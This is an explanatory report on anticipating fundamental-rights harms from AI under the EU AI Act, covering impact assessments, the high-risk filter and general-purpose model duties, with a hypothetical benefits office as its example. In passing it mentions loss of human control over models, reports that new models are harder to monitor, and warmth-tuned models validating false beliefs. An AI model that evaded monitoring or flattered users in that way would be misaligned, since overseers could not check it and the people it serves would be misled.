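# Anticipating Harms to Fundamental Rights from Poorly Understood AI Systems

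## Fundamental rights and the problem of foreseeing their violation

Fundamental rights are the basic rights and freedoms that a legal order guarantees to people, such as privacy, equal treatment and a fair trial. In international law they are usually called human rights. The European Union's main list is the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which became binding in 2009. Many of its articles match those of the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), a 1950 treaty that also covers many countries outside the EU. AI systems can affect these rights when public bodies, employers or banks use them to make or prepare decisions about people. Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, some of those organisations will have to try to foresee harm to these rights before they start using a system. This is hard, partly because of the nature of rights and partly because even the developers of an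 AI system often cannot say how it will behave.

In a hypothetical case, a city office receives 50,000 benefit applications a year. To process them faster, it plans to use a general-purpose language model, a model that can do many different tasks and that many different products build on, to summarise the applications and rank them by urgency. The company that develops the system and places it on the market is the provider. The city, which uses the system under its own authority, is the deployer. A case worker still signs every decision, but a summary that leaves out a disability, or a ranking that puts a family near the bottom, can determine who gets money in time.

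### The rights that AI touches most often

The city's plan is close to real practice. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), covers a system that transcribes and summarises conversations between benefit applicants and case workers. The agency interviewed 38 providers, deployers and experts about systems in asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits. The agency holds that AI can affect any right in the Charter, depending on the purpose and the setting, but some rights come up repeatedly.

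| Right | Charter article | How an AI system can touch it |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data protection | 7 and 8 | A tool records and condenses what applicants tell a case worker about their health or family. |
| Non-discrimination | 21 | A job-matching tool recommends transport jobs more often to men and care jobs more often to women. |
| Fair trial and effective remedy | 47 | Asylum applicants never learn that an AI system helped to search for information on their home country, so they cannot contest its use on appeal. |
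| Freedom of expression | 11 | People applying for benefits hold back because they know a system will analyse their words. |
| Social security and social assistance | 34 | A wrong output contributes to the refusal of a benefit. |
| Rights of the child | 24 | A reading test underrates children who speak another language at home. |

FRA itself set out the possibilities in the entries on expression and social assistance. The other entries draw on what the agency heard from people who build, use or study such systems.

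According to the European e-Justice Portal, the Charter protects people against national measures that implement EU law, so it does not cover everything a city does. A benefit scheme based purely on national law may fall outside it, though the ECHR and the national constitution still apply. Even then, EU data protection law will probably make the Charter apply to much of what the office does with applicants' files.

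### From interference to violation

An interference is anything that limits a right. A tax inspector who reads a bank statement interferes with privacy, usually lawfully. The interference becomes a violation only if it fails a legal test. (A few rights, such as the right not to suffer torture, allow no interference at all.) The conditions stand in Article 52 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, and Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, break its proportionality analysis into four questions. Put together and applied to the city office, the test runs as follows:

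1. A law must provide for the limit. The office needs a legal rule that lets it process application files in this way, and a manager's decision would not do.
2. The limit must leave the essence of the right intact. If applicants lost every means of challenging a refusal, nothing would remain of the right to a remedy, however much time the tool saved. An argument in the legal article *Limits on Limitations* is that courts should check this before they weigh anything, because otherwise the idea of an essence does no real work.
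3. The aim must be legitimate. Paying people sooner easily qualifies.
4. The measure must be suitable, meaning that it actually serves the aim. If case workers have to reread every file because they distrust the summaries, the tool fails here.
5. The measure must be necessary. Perhaps the office could sort applications by date and rent arrears, with no language model and far less personal data.
6. The benefit must outweigh the harm to the right. Twenty minutes saved per file may justify a small loss of privacy. It is much harder to defend if the ranking regularly pushes disabled applicants down the list.

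Dutch judges applied a version of this test to a real welfare system in 2020. The government had been running SyRI, a program that analysed a wide range of personal data to predict how likely people were to commit tax or benefits fraud (Human Rights Watch, 2020). The case concerned the right to private life in the ECHR, which has the same meaning and scope as the corresponding right in the Charter. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* reports that the court accepted that fraud detection met a "pressing social need". However, the court found that the law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and private life. IAPP's *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* lists the main reasons, which were that SyRI was too opaque, that it collected too much data, and that the purposes for collecting the data were not specific enough.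 The court's own summary, Rechtspraak's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, notes that the judges also stressed that a state has a special responsibility when it applies new technologies.

None of those reasons concerned an error rate, so a team that had tested only how accurately SyRI identified fraudsters would have learned little about whether the system was lawful.

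Only courts can establish that a right has been violated, so FRA advises assessors to treat any potential interference with a right as a risk. Assessors then estimate how severe a violation would be and how likely it is, which in effect requires them to predict both how a court would rule and how the AI system will behave.

### Why a rights violation is harder to foresee than a physical defect

Violations of fundamental rights are harder to define in advance than mechanical failures. An engineer can define brake failure as a car not stopping within a set number of metres. That definition applies in every town, and the driver will notice the failure. What counts as a rights violation can vary from place to place, and the people affected may not notice it.

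Harms to fundamental rights depend heavily on context. Mantelero's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026) contrasts AI in personalised medicine, where biased data may harm the right to health and equal treatment, with companion robots in education, where the concern is which values a robot conveys to children. Even systems with the same purpose can affect rights differently. Ferrigno and colleagues imagine a university that uses AI to allocate scholarships. If the system runs only with students' consent and stores little data, it promotes privacy. If the university drops consent and selects openly by low income, the system promotes social assistance at the expense of privacy. If it drops consent and selects by grades, the system promotes merit, also at the expense of privacy. A provider that sells the same product to universities making these different choices cannot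 give a single answer about its effect on rights.

The person harmed may also never find out. Human Rights Watch noted that people under suspicion could hardly challenge the government's decisions without knowing how SyRI calculated risk. A member of the public in Spain, discussing a police system that few people had heard of, asked FRA, "how am I going to know how to complain?" Deployers may not find out either. One organisation that uses AI to find security-related information in asylum hearings told FRA that it sends its reports to the security authorities and gets no feedback. In the city office, an applicant whose file sank to the bottom of the pile would see only a long wait, as applicants did before. An absence of complaints is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

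Whether an AI system violates a fundamental right is partly a matter of legal judgment, on which informed people differ and which can change. Ferrigno and colleagues discuss police use of facial recognition, which might be justified if it demonstrably improves safety, no less intrusive alternative exists, and safeguards such as bias audits are in place. If data later reveal systematic bias, that use may no longer be justified, even though the software has not changed. An assessment that was sound when it was made can therefore become wrong within months, for reasons that no test of the system at the time could have detected.

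### Why developers and users understand these systems poorly

All of this would be true of a paper form. AI adds a difficulty of its own, which has three separate sources.

Violations are hard to foresee partly because the inner workings of AI systems are opaque. A language model consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. Researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, gave an early illustration. A model's overall performance improves smoothly as developers make it larger, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. Versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit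 additions right less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average, and wrote that it was not clear when or why such jumps happen. Models have improved enormously since, but developers still cannot predict every behaviour that will emerge when they train a new one, according to the 2026 review.

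A provider's failure to understand its own system is different from secrecy, though the effect on an applicant may be the same. A court can order a government to disclose what it has withheld, but it cannot make a provider explain what the provider does not know. Outsiders could not understand SyRI because the state withheld the risk model and its indicators. The Dutch court saw no indication that SyRI used deep learning, IAPP reports.

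Open-ended use also makes violations hard to foresee. People can type anything into a language model, so some of what it can do stays unknown until somebody asks. The makers of AI Dungeon, a text-based game, had trained GPT-3 further for fantasy role-play, but players found inputs that made it discuss any topic. As Ganguli and colleagues observed, a product built for one purpose kept the full range of the underlying model's abilities. The city office would face the same problem. Case workers with a summarising tool may start asking it whether an applicant seems honest, a use that neither the provider nor the city assessed.

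Systems and their surroundings also change. Providers update models, and an update aimed at one trait can alter others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models further to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models, so a customer who reran the standard tests after such an update would not have detected the problem. We cannot infer from this experiment how often commercial updates have such effects. Even if the model stays fixed, a new benefit law or an influx of applicants who write in another language can expose the office's tool to conditions that nobody tested.

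Some behaviour therefore comes to light only in use. A study cited in the same review examined more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting and found that models with strong benchmark results still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. This is better evidence than the experiment on warmth because the users were real.

The split between provider and deployer makes violations harder to foresee. FRA notes that deployers may not know how a system was developed, while providers cannot anticipate every way customers will use it. The harm may arise from the combination of the model, which the provider knows, and the applicants, whom the city knows.

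### Risk and uncertainty

Much of what people who assess AI systems call "risk" is, strictly speaking, uncertainty. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for situations in which the distribution of outcomes across a group of cases is known, either by calculation or from past statistics. He spoke of "uncertainty" when the distribution is unknown, usually because the situation is too unusual to group with others.

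Flying is a risk in this sense. In 1959, about one in 25,000 departures in the United States and Canada ended in a fatal crash; in recent years, the figure for the United States or the EU has been about one in 29 million (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025, *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*). Analysts can calculate these odds because departures are much alike and nobody disputes what counts as a crash.

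If the city office knew that its tool dropped a decisive fact from one summary in 200, it could expect this to affect 250 applications a year and plan for them, for instance by hiring staff to check summaries. Before launch, however, it does not know the error rate. Results from other cities may not apply, because they concern other applicants and perhaps an older version of the model. Even if the office knew the rate, it would not know how many of those 250 people would suffer a violation, since case workers would catch some omissions and others would not change the outcome. The whole field is in a similar position. Participants in an expert workshop concluded, in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), that AI risk modelling is still nascent and that the available evidence limits how faithful its models can be.

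Knight also observed that people who lack real odds tend to state their opinion as a probability anyway, and then feel about it as they would about any other probability. A "2 out of 5" for likelihood on an assessment form may be an opinion of this kind. He thought the line between risk and uncertainty was not absolute, because grouping even loosely similar cases brings some regularity. Tests, trials and records from daily use are all ways to build such a group.

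### The order of the work

Anticipating harm starts with establishing whether the provider, the deployer or both must assess the system. The assessors then list the rights at stake and rate how severe and how likely each harm would be. If a deployer does this in a structured way before use and sets out what it will do about the harms, it has carried out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Testing follows, including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave, and somebody has to judge what a few hundred or thousand test cases imply for 50,000 real ones. The office might next run a pilot on a limited number of live applications before it switches over fully. After that, the provider and deployer monitor the system in use, and regulators or other outsiders may review the assessment. The deployer must return to its FRIA and update it when something in it changes, such as how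 often the office uses the tool or which groups of people it affects.

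## Who must assess a system, and when

The AI Act splits the work of foreseeing harm to rights between the provider of a high-risk system and some of its deployers. Under Article 9, the provider must manage the system's risks, including risks to fundamental rights, throughout the system's life. Under Article 27, certain deployers must carry out a FRIA before they first use the system. Neither duty applies yet to a system like the city office's, because in 2026 the EU postponed both by 16 months, to 2 December 2027.

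Both duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that must pass an outside check under other EU safety law, as many medical devices must. Others are high-risk because of their use. Annex III of the Act lists these uses under eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The entry on benefits covers systems that help a public authority judge who is eligible for essential assistance. FRA considers that even a tool that only transcribes and summarises conversations with applicants could fall under this entry, so the city should expect that its own tool could too.

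### The provider's duty

Article 9 requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to take measures against them. The provider must consider both the intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, which should probably include case workers asking a summarising tool to judge applicants' honesty. It is much less clear what "reasonably foreseeable" means for abilities nobody has discovered yet. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are working on technical standards that should make the duty more concrete.

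For most Annex III systems, the provider checks its own compliance and no outside body has to confirm the result. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies to any company that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever it is established.

### The deployer's duty

Lawmakers added an assessment by deployers because deployers know the setting better than providers do. This reason appears in a recital (an explanatory passage in the law), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* reproduces.

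The text of *Article 27* requires six things. The right-hand column shows what the city office might enter for each.

| What the FRIA must contain | What the city office might write |
|---|---|
| The deployer's processes in which it will use the system | Case workers see a summary and an urgency rank before they open the file. |
| The period and frequency of use | Every working day for two years, on all 50,000 applications a year. |
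| The categories of people and groups that the use is likely to affect | Applicants and their children, with separate entries for disabled people and people writing in a second language. |
| The specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account what the provider has disclosed | A summary omits a disability. A low rank delays money for a family facing eviction. |
| How human oversight will work, in line with the provider's instructions | A case worker reads the whole file before refusing anyone. |
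| What the deployer will do if a risk materialises, including internal governance and complaint mechanisms | A named manager can switch off the ranking. Applicants can ask for a review by someone who has not seen the summary. |

Article 27 does not specify how severe or likely a risk must be before the deployer has to act on it or abandon the planned use. A deployer could complete the form by accurately describing a serious risk and proposing a weak remedy. The Charter, data protection law and the rest of the Act would determine whether the use was lawful.

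The duty covers every body governed by public law that deploys an Annex III system, unless the system is for critical infrastructure. It also covers private organisations that provide public services. The recitals list education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of these services. Banks and insurers must carry out a FRIA when they use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance, but not when they use it to detect financial fraud.

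Many uses of high-risk systems fall outside this duty. A private company that ranks job applicants with AI uses a high-risk system, but it does not have to conduct an FRIA unless it provides a public service. A public hospital that recruits nurses with the same software must conduct one. If the hospital buys an AI diagnostic device that is high-risk only because it is a medical product, Article 27 does not apply, because it covers only the uses in Annex III. In all these cases, Article 9 still requires the provider to consider rights, but the provider may never have seen the workplace or ward where the system is used.

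A deployer must finish its fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before first using the system. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier FRIA or the provider's existing assessment. This saves cities from duplicating work, but it also lets them rely on predictions made for different applicants.

The duty to update the FRIA after launch depends on the deployer's judgement, because it applies only when the deployer "considers that" one of the six elements has changed or is out of date. The change is obvious if the office extends the tool to housing applications, but if the provider replaces the underlying model, the risks of harm may change while the office's procedures stay the same. Unless the office hears about the replacement, it will not know to update its assessment, and Article 27 sets no date for a routine review.

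Once the FRIA is complete, the deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. It does not need the authority's approval to start using the system. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025) describes the FRIA as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements beyond submitting the form. The recitals suggest that deployers "could" involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations, but Article 27 does not require the city to consult any applicants.

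Organisations may not do this well without help. None of the providers and deployers that FRA interviewed assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They looked mostly at data protection, technical performance and legal or business risk, and some also tested for bias. Nobody working on education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. The interviews show what these organisations overlooked without prompting, but they took place between mid-2024 and early 2025, long before the duty applied and before any official form existed. They therefore cannot show how organisations will behave once the duty binds them.

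### The delay and the draft template

The postponement comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of 8 July 2026 published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, six days before the original deadline for Annex III systems. High-risk products have until 2 August 2028, the year the Act takes full effect, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

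Not all critics of the Act have welcomed the change. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are mostly cosmetic, giving the EU more time without fixing the problem. By contrast, FRA warned before the Omnibus became law that changes to the Act should not jeopardise the protection of rights, and it urged providers and deployers to prepare whatever the timetable.

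The 16-month delay matters more than its length might suggest, because the Act treats older systems leniently. According to FRA's 2025 analysis, the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly, although systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A city that starts using such a tool in 2027 might therefore run it for three years before those rules apply to it. It is also unclear how a duty to assess a system "prior to deploying" it would work for a system that has been running since 2027.

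The city would almost certainly still need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). EU data protection law requires one when a use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and this tool processes health and family details of tens of thousands of applicants. A DPIA overlaps with a FRIA but starts from the handling of data, so an unfair delay in payment may receive less attention than a leak. The amended Article 27 allows a deployer to copy relevant parts of its DPIA into the FRIA or refer to them, whereas the earlier wording provided only that the FRIA should "complement" the DPIA. The change saves duplicate work, but offices that already think mainly about data protection may be tempted to stop at the DPIA.

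On 16 November 2026, the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announced a draft of the official questionnaire, which the AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act, wrote with input from FRA. Its questions follow the six elements of Article 27 in order. A draft explanatory notice covers which deployers need a FRIA, when they must carry it out, and how their duty relates to the provider's. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027. The Commission also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to try the draft on one of their own systems, and said it might have to choose among volunteers to balance sectors, sizes and countries.

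Deployers will have to use the final template, so its wording matters more than usual. The Commission plans to turn it into an online tool. In April 2025, the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions asked the Commission to consult the public meaningfully while developing the template, and called for separate guidance on how to conduct a FRIA (ENNHRI, 2025). FRA has recommended that the template cover privacy, equal treatment and access to a remedy in every case, and that accompanying guidance give examples for each high-risk area. Since people in education forgot the right to education, such examples could help more than further general questions about "impact".

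Public bodies that do not want to wait can use *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, from ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights. It divides the assessment into five phases and addresses public authorities in particular.

### How a provider can classify its way out

A provider can avoid all of this if it concludes that its Annex III system is not high-risk after all. Article 6(3) contains what people who work with the Act call the filter. It exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The exemption is available if the system does at least one of these things:

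- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of something that a human has already done;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a human assessment unless a human properly reviews it;
- it performs a preparatory task.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means using a person's data to evaluate personal aspects such as their health or likely behaviour.

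Whether the city must assess its tool can depend on how the provider designs it. Ranking applicants by urgency means evaluating their health and finances from their files, which looks very much like profiling. If the provider removed the ranking and sold only the summaries, it could argue that summarising is preparatory, since a case worker reads the summary and then decides. The city would then have no duty to carry out a FRIA, because Article 27 covers only high-risk systems, and the provider would not owe it the information that buyers of high-risk systems receive. The provider makes this classification and gains most from the exemption, which does nothing to help the applicant whose disability was left out of the summary.

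A filter is sensible because benefits offices also use programs that convert scanned letters into text or spot duplicate files, and treating these like an eligibility algorithm would cost a lot and protect few people. Two experts told FRA that uncertainty about classification can make organisations reluctant to use high-risk systems, or lead them to classify similar systems differently.

FRA objects to how much room the filter's conditions leave providers, though it does not ask for the filter to be abolished. Preparatory work can decide a case, and the agency gives the example of software that analyses asylum seekers' speech to help establish where they come from. A provider might call this preparation, but if the software gets the origin wrong and no official corrects it, the error threatens the right to asylum. In its press release, FRA makes the same point about simple tasks such as file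 handling, which can affect people's rights when the results are inaccurate.

The interviews give the objection some support. People discussing the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk. One person thought a system was not high-risk because it did not process personal data, and another because existing safeguards had ruled out every risk. Neither reason appears in the Act. The provider of a reading test for young children called its system a narrow procedural task because it was a small part of something larger. In contrast, two people developing a broader tool for benefits case workers, which included transcription and summaries, regarded it as high-risk because it would contribute to decisions. A developer of another benefits system admitted that, although a human decides, "perhaps one just presses the button and accepts" what the AI suggests.

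This is evidence of confusion rather than deliberate evasion, and most of it predates any official guidance. The European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline. LexBlog reports that they are non-binding and cover the filter. FRA wants the filter to be read narrowly, and wants the Commission to delete any of its four conditions that providers interpret too broadly. The Act allows the Commission to do this on "concrete and reliable evidence".

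Such evidence may be hard to gather. According to FRA, a provider that uses the filter must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, with a short summary of its grounds. However, the public cannot see the entries on law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, where the people affected are often least able to complain. Providers in those areas also do not have to submit the summary.

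### General-purpose models

The duties described so far depend on somebody having decided what a system is for. The developer of a general-purpose model has not decided this, so the Act classifies as high-risk the system that a company builds on the model for a listed use, rather than the model itself.

The city office could itself become a provider if, instead of using a separately built system, it subscribed to a general chatbot and instructed it to rank applications. Article 25 gives the provider's duties to anyone who changes the intended purpose of an existing system in a way that makes it high-risk. The office would then have to manage risks under Article 9 for a model it did not train and cannot inspect.

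Article 55 places separate duties on the developers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can designate others. The developer must evaluate the model (including through adversarial testing), assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties don't apply if the city's supplier builds on a model outside this group.

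The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the many products built on a model. The impact can come from the model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. But a violation of one person's rights, however grave, is not a systemic risk.

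The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns these duties into a procedure. It appeared in July 2025, and developers may sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over the model;
- help with cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale.

To identify other risks, the developer considers the five types listed in Appendix 1.1 of the Code. One type is risks to fundamental rights such as privacy, non-discrimination and freedom of expression. The developer lists what could go wrong, then decides which items meet the definition of a systemic risk. Only those receive the full assessment.

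Suppose a developer notices that its model tends to leave disabilities out of summaries. The effect could reach hundreds of thousands of people through different products, which is a reason to treat it as systemic. But older and smaller models also leave things out, so the developer could conclude that the problem is not specific to advanced capabilities and stop assessing it. The developer has no such discretion over a model's ability to help design a pathogen, which it must assess in full.

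This is why critics say the Code sidelines fundamental rights. The first draft, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks that developers could choose to consider. Civil society groups and members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act protested. The final text requires signatories to consider fundamental rights when they search for risks, but does not put them back among the risks that every signatory must assess in full. Critics can also cite the Act's recitals, which list harmful bias and discrimination among the risks such models may pose.

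The narrower focus is defensible, though. Whether a summary discriminates depends on the applicants, the benefit rules and what the case worker does next, none of which the model's developer can see. The Act already makes others responsible for those settings. Somebody who wants to build a weapon can use a model directly, with no organisation like a benefits office in between, so if the developer does not look for that danger, probably nobody will. A fixed list of four risks is also easier to enforce than a duty to consider everything that might affect a Charter right.

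This defence is convincing for the city's tool only if the developer passes on what it knows. It is weaker for uses outside Annex III. When millions of people ask a chatbot about their debts or marriages, usually no deployer has to carry out a FRIA, and the developer may be the only organisation that can detect a pattern of harm.

Unlike the FRIA, these model duties are already enforceable. The AI Office gained its powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how companies that sign the code should divide the oversight, ownership, monitoring and independent checking of systemic risk internally. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter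 #115*, reports that the Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The newsletter also summarises an open letter from three civil society organisations, supported by researchers and two members of the European Parliament. The letter's signatories complain that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify those claims, including evaluation results.

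### What a deployer needs to know and may not get

To complete the fourth row of its FRIA, the city office needs to know how often the tool omits a decisive fact, and whether it does so more often for some groups. It also needs to know which model the tool runs on, what the tests covered, and whether the provider will announce updates in advance.

Article 13 gives the city part of this information. The provider of a high-risk system must supply understandable instructions that describe the system's capabilities and limitations, help users interpret its output and, "when appropriate" in FRA's summary, show how it performs for particular groups. A provider can meet that requirement by reporting average accuracy and a breakdown by sex and age. The instructions may include nothing about disabled applicants or people who write in a second language, because the provider never had enough of their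 files to test.

The provider may not have the answer either, because if it builds on another company's model, it depends on what that company discloses. Article 53 obliges developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations, while respecting trade secrets. This documentation goes to the provider, not the city. Developers that follow the Code send their detailed reports on systemic risk to the AI Office and need to publish at most a summarized version. A finding about omissions in the summaries a model writes might never have entered such a report.

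Information can therefore get lost at each step between the developer and the case worker. The city has the best chance of recovering some of it before signing the contract, when it can demand test results by group, notice of model changes, and permission to run its own tests. After signing, it has much less bargaining power. A small town that buys a standard product may never have had much, and will have to treat every unanswered question as a gap in its prediction.

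### Duties outside the AI Act

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty the EU signed in September 2024, binds states rather than individual deployers. Article 16 requires its parties to ensure that someone identifies, assesses and mitigates risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty covers public authorities and private actors working for them, but lets each state choose how to address risks from other private actors. It enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. A non-binding method called HUDERIA accompanies the treaty.

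South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies that offer products or services using "high-impact" AI, which includes AI used in some public decisions about who qualifies for services, must "endeavour" to assess the effect on fundamental rights beforehand, a much weaker duty than Article 27 imposes. However, public bodies must give preference to products that have been assessed, so companies that hope to sell to them have a commercial reason to do an assessment. Companies first decide for themselves whether their AI is high-impact, much as under the EU's filter, but they can ask the responsible minister to confirm their decision.

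Canada has the longest experience with these assessments. Since 2020, federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before putting an automated decision system into operation, and to update it when the system's functions or scope change. The assessment is a questionnaire that produces a score and one of four impact levels. The level determines the safeguards required. At the two highest levels, for example, a human must make the final decision. The rules explicitly include systems that support an official's judgement, so they still apply when a case worker signs the decision letter. Departments must publish the results, which outsiders can challenge. The rules do not cover provinces, cities or private companies.

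In the United States, Office of Management and Budget memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deployment and complete an impact assessment that considers, among other things, the effects on privacy and civil rights. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these and other minimum practices, and must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply unless a senior official grants a waiver. Article 27 does not require a deployer to stop using a system if the assessment turns out badly. But the American requirements apply only where the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects. An agency using the city's tool could argue that the case worker's own reading of the file is the principal basis. Whether that is true would depend on how many case workers still open the file.

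## Listing the rights a system could violate

Assessors need a list of the ways the system could violate people's rights, whichever law requires the assessment. If a harm is missing from the list, nobody will rate its severity or design a test for it, and the office will probably not look for it after launch. Article 27 requires a deployer to set out the specific risks of harm, but it contains no method for finding them.

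### What people list without a method

FRA's interviews give some idea of which rights organisations identify on their own. The interviews covered systems in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Of the 38 interviewees, 26 worked for providers, deployers or organisations that were both, and the other 12 were experts, such as academics and staff of human rights bodies.

None of the 26 had a structured assessment of rights, but some relied on informal practices or assumptions. A provider of recruitment software described quarterly meetings about the assumptions behind its test data, which "operated as a risk management system" but were not called one. A deployer in asylum said it was an unspoken premise that its search tool did not compromise the rights to asylum, a fair trial and equal treatment. One education provider analysed risks with a structured method, but according to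 FRA this was still not a structured assessment of rights.

FRA compared the rights that interviewees mentioned with those that the systems could affect according to its own legal research.

| Area | Providers and deployers interviewed | Rights they mentioned | Rights that experts added | Rights that FRA added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum | 6 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Education | 5 | 8 | none | 1 |
| Employment | 4 | 6 | none | 6 |
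| Law enforcement | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Public benefits | 8 | 9 | none | 4 |

The figures count articles of the Charter, and they overstate the interviewees' awareness of rights, because a right counts as mentioned even if only one person alluded to it. In public benefits, five of the eight providers and deployers mentioned bias, and five mentioned privacy or data protection. One was convinced that the system posed no risk to rights. Nobody named the right to social security and social assistance, which benefits systems exist to deliver, although one provider did mention lost income.

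Asking about specific rights helped a little. The provider of a tool that detects asylum seekers' dialects saw no risk to the right to asylum when the interviewer asked about it, but later said the tool's evidence might influence the asylum decision.

The study is small and does not represent all providers and deployers. A careful developer could also protect a right without naming it in an interview, for example by guarding against wrongly refused benefits without having heard of Article 34 of the Charter. And FRA identified the additional rights through legal reasoning about what could go wrong, so they are not evidence that these systems harmed anyone. Still, the interviews suggest that knowing a system well is not enough to know which rights it could affect.

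### HUDERIA's route from a description to a list

HUDERIA is the Council of Europe's method for assessing the risks AI systems pose to fundamental rights. The Council is an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, and the Alan Turing Institute in the UK prepared the original proposal for the method. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) divides the work into a context-based risk analysis (COBRA), an engagement process, a fuller assessment of risks and impacts, and a mitigation plan. COBRA produces the first version of the list of rights a system could violate, in four steps: scoping, analysis of risk factors, mapping of impacts, and triage.

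In scoping, the team describes the system's purpose, setting and data, how far humans are involved, who could be affected, and who is responsible for what. The wording affects how easily the team can see possible harms. Writing that the city office's tool "summarises applications" makes it sound like a filing aid, while writing that it determines what a case worker reads first, and which family's file waits until next week, already makes most of the possible harms clear.

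The team then looks for risk factors, which are features of a system or its surroundings that are associated with a higher chance of harm, whether or not they cause it. The Council of Europe's resource lists contain 34 questions about risk factors: ten on the area of application, sixteen on design and development, and eight on deployment. Here are six of the questions, shortened, with answers the city office might give.

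| Context | Question | The city office's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Will the people affected "include those who may be significantly or disproportionately impacted"? | Yes. Most applicants have little money, and some are disabled or face eviction. |
| Application | How many people will the system affect if it scales as planned? | 50,000 applicants a year, plus their partners and children. |
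| Design | Does the system use techniques that are "inherently hard to fully explain, predict or verify"? | Yes, a language model. The same file may produce two different summaries. |
| Design | Could somebody repurpose the system? | Yes. Case workers could ask it whether an applicant seems honest. |
| Deployment | Could people over-rely on the output, so that human oversight becomes "illusory"? | Probably, if they have only a few minutes for each file. |
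| Deployment | Does the system "directly take, review or substantially inform decisions"? | It informs them, and its ranking largely settles who waits. |

Together, these answers show where to look for a violation, though none of them describes one. Unpredictable summaries and hurried case workers would each do limited damage alone, but the office has to worry about case workers relying on unpredictable summaries because they don't have time to read the whole file.

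In the mapping step, the team uses the answers to identify possible violations. It works out how close the system is to decisions about people, picks the relevant areas of concern from a list of seventeen, and describes each possible impact and how it would differ between groups. The team then makes a first estimate of severity and likelihood.

The Council of Europe also supplies a table that matches sectors to areas of concern, to save time. For access to public benefits, the table lists dignity and integrity, privacy, equality, religion and belief, property, health and social protection, and children. An office using this row would find social protection, which nobody working on benefits mentioned in FRA's interviews, and property, which in human rights law covers more than physical goods.

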